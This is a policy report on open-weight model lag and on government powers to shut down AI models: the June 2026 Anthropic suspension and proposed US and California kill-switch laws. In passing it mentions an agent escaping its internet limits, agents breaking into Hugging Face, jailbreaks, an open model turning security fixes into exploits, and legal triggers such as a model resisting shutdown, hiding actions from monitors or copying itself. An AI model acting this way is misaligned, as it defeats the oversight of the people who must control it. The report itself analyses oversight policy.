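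### How far behind they are

The lag of an open model is the time between the day a closed model first reached a given score and the day someone published weights that match it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the lag for major releases since May 2024, using an index that combines many tests. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days. The later K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before. By 3 December, no better open model was available, and 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score.

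Using its own index, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged closed ones by three months on average. In May 2026 its estimate was four months. Mozilla reached a similar figure by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models that were four to seven months old. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, rated it equal to a closed model from December 2025 on general ability and to one from February 2026 on hacking. In its full assessment, CAISI still rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

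| Measured by | What was compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
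| Raschka, December 2026 | K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 175 days at release |

The true gap is probably somewhat larger than most of these figures. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Developers can also train on published test questions, which raises scores without making a model much more useful. Some comparisons using unpublished questions found a gap almost twice as large.

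Smaller models run on much cheaper equipment. Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, has a version with 31 billion weights. Rounded to half a byte each, they take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming card. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top closed model in September, the best that runs on one server scored 10 points below, and the best open model of any size scored three points below.

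Small models improve quickly too. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. If that still holds, a home computer will be able to run models as good as the best of December 2026 by the end of 2027.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA, the largest with 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for the weights and agree not to use them commercially.

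About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people who already had the file kept sharing it. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 training that version to follow instructions.

Meta tried to control who received the weights but failed, because a single recipient could pass them on. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

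### Who could still stop something

Most people get open models from Hugging Face. It had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models when Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. Its page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* offers the model's files and short commands to download and run it. Removing the page would stop people who won't look elsewhere, as closing Napster and kino.to did, but developers could publish models on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China.

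Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They are concerned about competition, but the purchase would also matter in a halt, because the US government could then go to one company to restrict both chips and downloads. Nvidia would be reluctant to restrict downloads, since people who download open models need chips to run them.

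Companies that rent out computing power are a stronger control point for the largest models. Few people own 18 suitable chips, so most users of K3.1 Pro will pay a company that hosts it. Moonshot's licence requires any host with revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement, so Moonshot should know who its biggest hosts are. But Moonshot is subject to the Chinese government, and an American order would reach only the hosts under American jurisdiction. A customer could also rent bare machines and install the weights without telling the cloud company what the machines were for.

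So far, the United States has acted mainly on its own purchases. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including outside services that use its models (The Korea Times, *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*, 2026). Companies and private users can keep running DeepSeek's models. An interagency panel had also approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). By mid-October it had still taken no such step against Chinese makers of open models (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026).

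A government has the most control over a model's weights before they are published. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. During those 12 days it presumably had the only copies, so an order from Beijing to that one company could have kept the weights private.

Developers can also limit a model's abilities before release. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training, and says the published version solves 81% of the problems in one of its own hacking tests, while a version trained with that data solves 90.5%. But DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, so Moonshot's precaution makes little difference to an attacker who can download a rival's model.

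New American rules also target future models. In November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips to limit China's training of its best models, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). If the rules work, they will delay later Chinese releases, but people will still have the weights Chinese companies have already published.

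Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to restricting the open release of high-risk models. Designing models to run only on particular hardware, or so that nobody can retrain them for dangerous uses, would keep working after a release or leak, but both measures are far from ready.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

Even a developer that had never published a model's weights would struggle to show that it had destroyed them. Barnett explains that training a frontier model produces many copies of the weights, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save its progress repeatedly. An inspector would need to account for every copy.

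Even perfect records of the training might not rule out a secret copy of the weights. Attackers can sometimes extract data from a chip by measuring physical effects such as its power use, and a developer could do this to its own hardware more easily than an outsider. By the time a government learned what the model could do and started watching the company, someone might already have taken a copy.

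Even if a Chinese company really did delete a dangerous model, American officials would have only Beijing's word for it. If they didn't believe it, they would have a reason to keep their own model.

Barnett and colleagues propose an alternative in which a government would have to monitor the developer's machines and probably every cluster large enough to run the model. They hope consumer computers can be exempt, unless sufficiently advanced models have spread.

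### The dispute over open weights

Barnett concludes that governments must prevent catastrophically dangerous models from being trained. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause disaster directly, help build others that could, or become dangerous after modification. He argues that a single copy in the wrong hands could be enough, that running a copy is cheap, and that nobody can reverse a release. He considers five changes almost impossible to reverse, and three of them are developing such a model, releasing it, and releasing one that can operate without people.

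There is good evidence that models are cheap to run and that releasing them is irreversible. K3.1 Pro needs slightly more hardware than Barnett's estimate implies, but models of a given ability keep getting smaller. His first premise is much less certain, and he doesn't claim that existing models meet it.

The lag figures complicate his conclusion, because closed models have usually reached a given ability two to seven months before an open one. Governments could therefore test closed models and block the release of open ones that were about to match them. That would cost much less than stopping training. But it would do nothing about a closed developer that lost control of its model or had its weights stolen, and every country with a capable developer would have to take part. It also relies on testers recognising the danger in time, and Barnett argues that nobody knows how to identify the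 point of no return in advance.

People who favour halting only the leading companies can also point out that public models lag behind. In an emergency of a few weeks, no public model is likely to catch up with the one that caused the alarm. K3.1 Pro, which had one of the shortest lags on record, was still two months behind. A halt would also remove most large-scale use of the most capable systems, since nobody can serve millions of people from a few hidden machines.

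A longer halt would lose that advantage. If the closed developers had stopped on 3 December 2026 and the open ones had continued at their usual pace, the open ones would have caught up between about March and July 2027. They might have slowed as they got closer, because some may train their models on closed models' answers. Anthropic alleged in October that others were doing this with its Claude models on an industrial scale, according to Zhou, and introduced measures to prevent it. Nobody outside these companies knows how much they depend on closed models' answers.

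A model that trails the best ones can also still do harm. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes for six releases into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, although Epoch measured it as six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The lag is useful mainly as time for defenders to prepare, and AISI found it had shortened from 6–10 months for earlier open models to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2. Safeguards add little protection because users run open models on their own machines and can easily bypass the safeguards, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains.

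Supporters of open weights have a different fear, that one government or a few companies could decide who may use AI. Mozilla's report describes speech models that a New Zealand broadcaster built for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a phone app that helps East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal. No company can switch these off remotely. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares the situation with the early web, when one company tried to control how people reached it.

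Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't.

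The short lag supports the case for openness, since models that were years behind would be a much weaker safeguard. But open models protect individuals less than organisations, because the best ones need at least a server and those that fit on a single graphics processor are well behind. The safeguard also depends on a few developers continuing to publish. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full recipe for its training data, so users could keep the model they had but could not easily rebuild it or make a successor.

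A halt that stopped future releases would therefore gradually weaken this safeguard too, even if everyone kept the weights they already had. How much that matters depends on whether a dangerous model or a monopoly on AI is the greater risk. People who expect neither soon can support open releases now and accept limits later, but only if governments test models before developers release the weights. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover only certain closed models.

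## What has a government shutdown order achieved so far, and what would new laws add?

A government that wants to stop a closed model only has to reach its developer. In June 2026 the US government did this with one letter to Anthropic, and within hours the company withdrew its two newest models from every customer.

### The letter and the cutoff

The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were two versions of one system. Fable 5 was available to the general public, with safeguards meant mainly to keep the public from using the system's hacking abilities. Mythos 5 went to a limited group without some of those safeguards, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

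Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter directed Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

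The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off Americans too, because it would otherwise have had to verify every user's nationality, according to ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*. A payment card or an internet address can suggest where a customer lives, but neither establishes citizenship. Many requests also come from other companies' software, which may serve hundreds of employees through one account. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that they might be breaking export rules if a single foreign contractor used such a tool, even in an American office.

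In a blog post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access to Fable 5. The model still worked for him at 9:01 p.m., so he ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. It last replied at 9:57 p.m. and failed at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, with an error message that told him to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Other users may have lost access earlier or later.

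His log seems to conflict with reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. That deadline would have passed at 6:51 p.m., more than three hours before he lost access. Anthropic mentioned no deadline in its statement, and the government did not publish the letter, so the reports remain unconfirmed.

On 11 September 2001, controllers cleared about 4,500 aircraft from the sky in two and a half hours. Anthropic took nearly twice as long to turn off two models on its own service. Blocking a model there is a small technical job, so lawyers and managers probably spent most of that time working out what the letter required.

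It is less clear how quickly the models disappeared from other companies' platforms. Anthropic said only that it was removing access for all users. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check whether any provider was still sending their requests to the suspended models through a managed service.

### Who got the models back, and when

The government restored access for some organisations before others. In the last full week of June, it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) instead describes the group as a small number of American cybersecurity firms. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the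 letter. Officials reopened the banks in much the same way in 1933, starting with those they trusted most.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the terms in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards.

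The order therefore achieved more than a temporary suspension. The administration had earlier asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. After refusing that request, the company obeyed the order the same evening. It had a lot to lose by defying Washington, having just filed to go public after investors valued it at $965 billion.

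The effect reached OpenAI without any published order. At the government's request, the company limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process was not "optimal". Another developer would now have good reason to expect a letter if it refused such a request.

### What the order left running

The order suspended access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic's other models kept working, and so did its competitors' models. Anthropic had never released the weights of either suspended model, so no outside copies were running, and it could restore the service as soon as the government allowed. Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access, but nobody has reported that the order stopped any training. The order tested a control point, but it was much narrower than an industry-wide halt.

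There is little evidence of where users went in the meantime. The easiest move was to Opus 4.8, which the error message recommended and Greenberg Traurig discussed with clients. Others could use OpenAI's models. Some may have turned to open models, though these were months behind and lacked Fable 5's full abilities. Mozilla's count of heavy open-model use on OpenRouter dates from August, so it can't show whether anyone switched because of the June order.

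Anthropic's account implies that the halt removed very little danger. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It also said that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. If so, nearly all of the worrying activity could have moved to other models at once, and d in the leakage formula was close to 1. But Anthropic had a strong interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not published its evidence. If officials knew of something worse, the 18 days may have helped to fix it.

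### A law written for something else

The order's legal basis is also uncertain. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, an analysis on the national security law site Just Security, identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source of authority. Under that act, the Commerce Department can send a company a private notice, known as an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and often follows them with public rules.

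An ordinary letter of this kind concerns sales to particular buyers. The June letter covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model. Just Security also describes a tool that finds software flaws as an odd fit for a power aimed at weapons of mass destruction. Roosevelt relied on a similarly ill-fitting statute to close the banks in 1933, but Congress approved his order three days later, and it passed no such law for the June letter.

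*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports reactions to the order. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" because the administration favoured exporting advanced AI chips to China while barring the British from using American models. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, expected the order to push Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies.

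Some people suspected the order was motivated by a grudge, because earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security pointed out that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company must do to remove it.

Anthropic mainly objected to the standard for a recall. It doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the government could recall every new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The objection is persuasive against the letter as Anthropic described it. A government could answer it by setting a threshold, such as acting only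 on jailbreaks that give users abilities no other public model offers, but Commerce announced no such rule.

Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic, arguing that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. He also noted that attempts to restrict software exports, such as the limits on encryption in the 1990s, have generally failed. That precedent applies better to open weights, which people can copy, than to Fable 5, which they could use only through servers that Anthropic controlled.

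### What the House bill would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July to give the government a dedicated shutdown power. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. It also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability.

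The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security would give the orders, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order, and officials, who would have no direct control over the system, could then check the company's compliance through audits and inspections.

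The computing power used to develop a company's system would have to be worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company would also have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The first test depends on the price of computing. The example run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 69 million hours on one H100 chip, so it would cross the threshold if an hour cost more than about $1.45. DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, took the equivalent of 2.8 million hours and would cross the threshold only at about $36 an hour. Experiments before the final run might also count, which would bring in more models. But if computing gets cheaper, a run of any given size will eventually fall below the threshold unless the department revises it. The bill requires the department to consider a revision every year.

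The second test could exclude new models. If the $500 million has to come from the particular system, a model released this year would have earned nothing last year, so its developer would not be covered until January at the earliest. On that reading, Anthropic would not have been covered for Fable 5 in June 2026. The department could fix this by rule, or it could read "technology" to mean all of a company's large models.

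An order also needs a trigger. The secretary must find that a "covered incident" has already occurred, outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- concealment of an ability or action from a monitoring system
- loss of control, where the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

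Only the second kind requires any damage, so officials could act early on a model that hid its actions. But the bill is a poor fit for three of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026. In June the government feared a jailbreak, which usually means that a person is misusing a model, and nobody had reported harm. Lawyers could argue about whether a jailbroken model is pursuing an unintended goal. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The agent that got past its internet limits on 20 September was still in training, so presumably customers could not use it either. Lieu's office still presented the bill as an answer to the June and July incidents.

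A company that broke the rules could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a year of defiance would cost $7.3 billion, so a company that earned more than that from a model would lose less by paying the fine than by shutting the model down. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would want to fight that case. But the fine comes only after notice and a hearing, when the emergency may be over.

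A company that thought an order was mistaken would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for that court to rule. This process is still clearer than the one Anthropic described in June, when the letter gave no details of the concern and the government offered only verbal evidence.

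### Released weights in the House bill

The bill mentions weights in three places, but none of them gives officials power over copies that other people hold. When the department updates the definitions, it must consider how a developer makes its weights available. A company under an order must preserve the weights. A system that gains access to its own weights without permission counts as out of control.

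The bill applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only posted its weights for download might not be covered. A company that hosts open models for paying customers could be covered if it earned enough. The owner of 18 chips who runs a private copy would not be covered, and the bill also exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

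The department could still use the bill against open releases. A covered company must keep the ability to shut its system down, and it loses that ability once strangers have the weights. If the department decided that publishing the weights broke the rule, large American developers could no longer release the weights of their biggest models. If it decided that shutting down the developer's own service was enough, the rule would do nothing about the copies. The bill leaves that choice to officials, although almost nothing else in the text matters as much for halting an activity spread among many people.

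As of 26 November the bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it does not pass by then it will lapse, but Lieu could reintroduce it in the new House, which Democrats will control.

### Switches that companies would control

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a weaker version, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

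A law like that would help if a system escaped and its developer wanted to stop it but couldn't. It would have changed nothing in June, when Anthropic could have turned off Fable 5 at any time and preferred not to. Kennedy's description of his bill also refers to selling models, so the bill may not cover open models, which developers often give away.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligence. Kennedy rejected the committee, saying it would cause further delay. A loosely worded bill could cover ordinary software, as Paul feared, but a cost threshold like the one in the House bill would address most of that concern.

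*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators also had a bill from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley before them at the time, but expected neither these nor Kennedy's bill to move soon. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also drafting a law that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Of these proposals, the power to block a model would be the most useful against open weights if officials could use it before publication, while one developer still has the only copies.

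### California's plan

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch. On 18 September 2026 he asked state agencies how to require one, Jefferson Public Radio reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' November report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

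California's proposed trigger is broader than the one in the House bill because officials could act before any incident. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the AI, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. CalMatters describes the state's power as applying when a company refuses to contain its own system, so the developer would normally act first.

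California would also require more preparation in advance. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, explains that companies would write containment plans with their cloud providers. The plans would cover stopping training runs, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test them regularly to see whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These tests would take place before a shutdown was needed, whereas the House bill would let the government verify a shutdown after ordering it.

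The proposal would shorten the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or to 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. The House bill keeps 15 days. Officials can't order a halt to something they haven't heard about, so the reporting deadline may affect how quickly a shutdown happens more than the wording of the shutdown power does.

According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already deployed on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. The difficulty applies both to a model that an agent has copied to a stranger's machine and to one that its developer published on purpose. The plan relies on testing to prevent the first case. In the second, a state could at most require tests before release, and the governor's summary does call for independent testing throughout training, development and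 deployment.

California can reach many of the leading developers because they are based there, and Anthropic's compliance in June suggests that one letter would be enough. The state would have more trouble enforcing an order against a company in Beijing. Congress could also limit the state's powers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but the revised text had not appeared by 26 November. The original bill, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would threaten California's audits and reporting deadlines more directly than the state's shutdown power.

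The recommendations are not binding until the Legislature acts. Lawmakers could propose bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said he was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent testing, but he did not mention the shutdown power in the remarks CalMatters quoted.

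### Britain and the White House

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US* (Hale, 2026) objects in its headline that a switch in Britain would not stop the United States from building superintelligence. This is an argument about leakage, since a British order could reach only activity in Britain, even if the danger came from a system running in Virginia or Texas.

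The argument is sound within limits, but it would justify inaction by any country except the United States and perhaps China. The British government could still order a cloud company to close a data centre in Britain if an escaped system were running there, whatever anyone did abroad. Britain also already depends on American decisions. The June order cut off British users along with everyone else, and some European lawmakers described it as a "kill switch" that strengthened the case for Europe to build its own AI.

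President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", and Jefferson Public Radio judged federal regulation unlikely while he wants faster development. If he vetoed a shutdown bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Yet his Commerce Department carried out the June suspension. His administration seems willing to use such a power case by case, in private letters, but much less willing to write down when it applies. In June he also signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before their trusted partners receive it.

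### The five questions

| Question | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many parties must act? | One company | The company that receives the order | The company whose system goes wrong | The developer and its cloud providers |
| Can they see the activity and stop it? | Yes, but they couldn't tell foreigners from Americans | Yes, on their own service | Yes, if they notice the problem | Yes, and outsiders would test this |
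| Will they obey? | Yes, in under five hours | Probably, given the fines | There is no order to obey | Probably, unless a court intervenes |
| Can people do it another way? | Older Claude models and competitors' models | Models below the thresholds and open models | Models given away for free | Developers outside the state's reach and open models |
| Does what is in circulation keep working? | No, Anthropic had the only weights | Yes, if others hold the weights | Yes, if others hold the weights | Yes, as the report concedes |

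The first three rows are nearly as favourable as they were for air traffic control. All the proposals would act on the developer's own service, the control point that worked in June, and would mainly make the use of that control point more predictable. Companies would know in advance what they had to be able to do, and under the House bill or California's plan they would also know what could trigger an order and how to contest it.

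The fourth row depends on how many developers an order covers. The House bill does not prevent officials from sending orders to several companies at once, but each order requires an incident involving that company's system. If one developer's model escaped, the government could not use this power to stop other developers' similar models as a precaution, whereas the FAA grounded every airline after four hijackings. An industry-wide halt would require a different law or voluntary cooperation.

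None of these proposals would remove the power Commerce used in June. Even if the House bill became law, the department could still send a private letter about a model the bill did not cover, without waiting for an incident. Until a new law passes, Anthropic's commitments to get Fable 5 back and Lutnick's right to reimpose the restrictions are the closest thing to a working federal procedure for shutting down a model.
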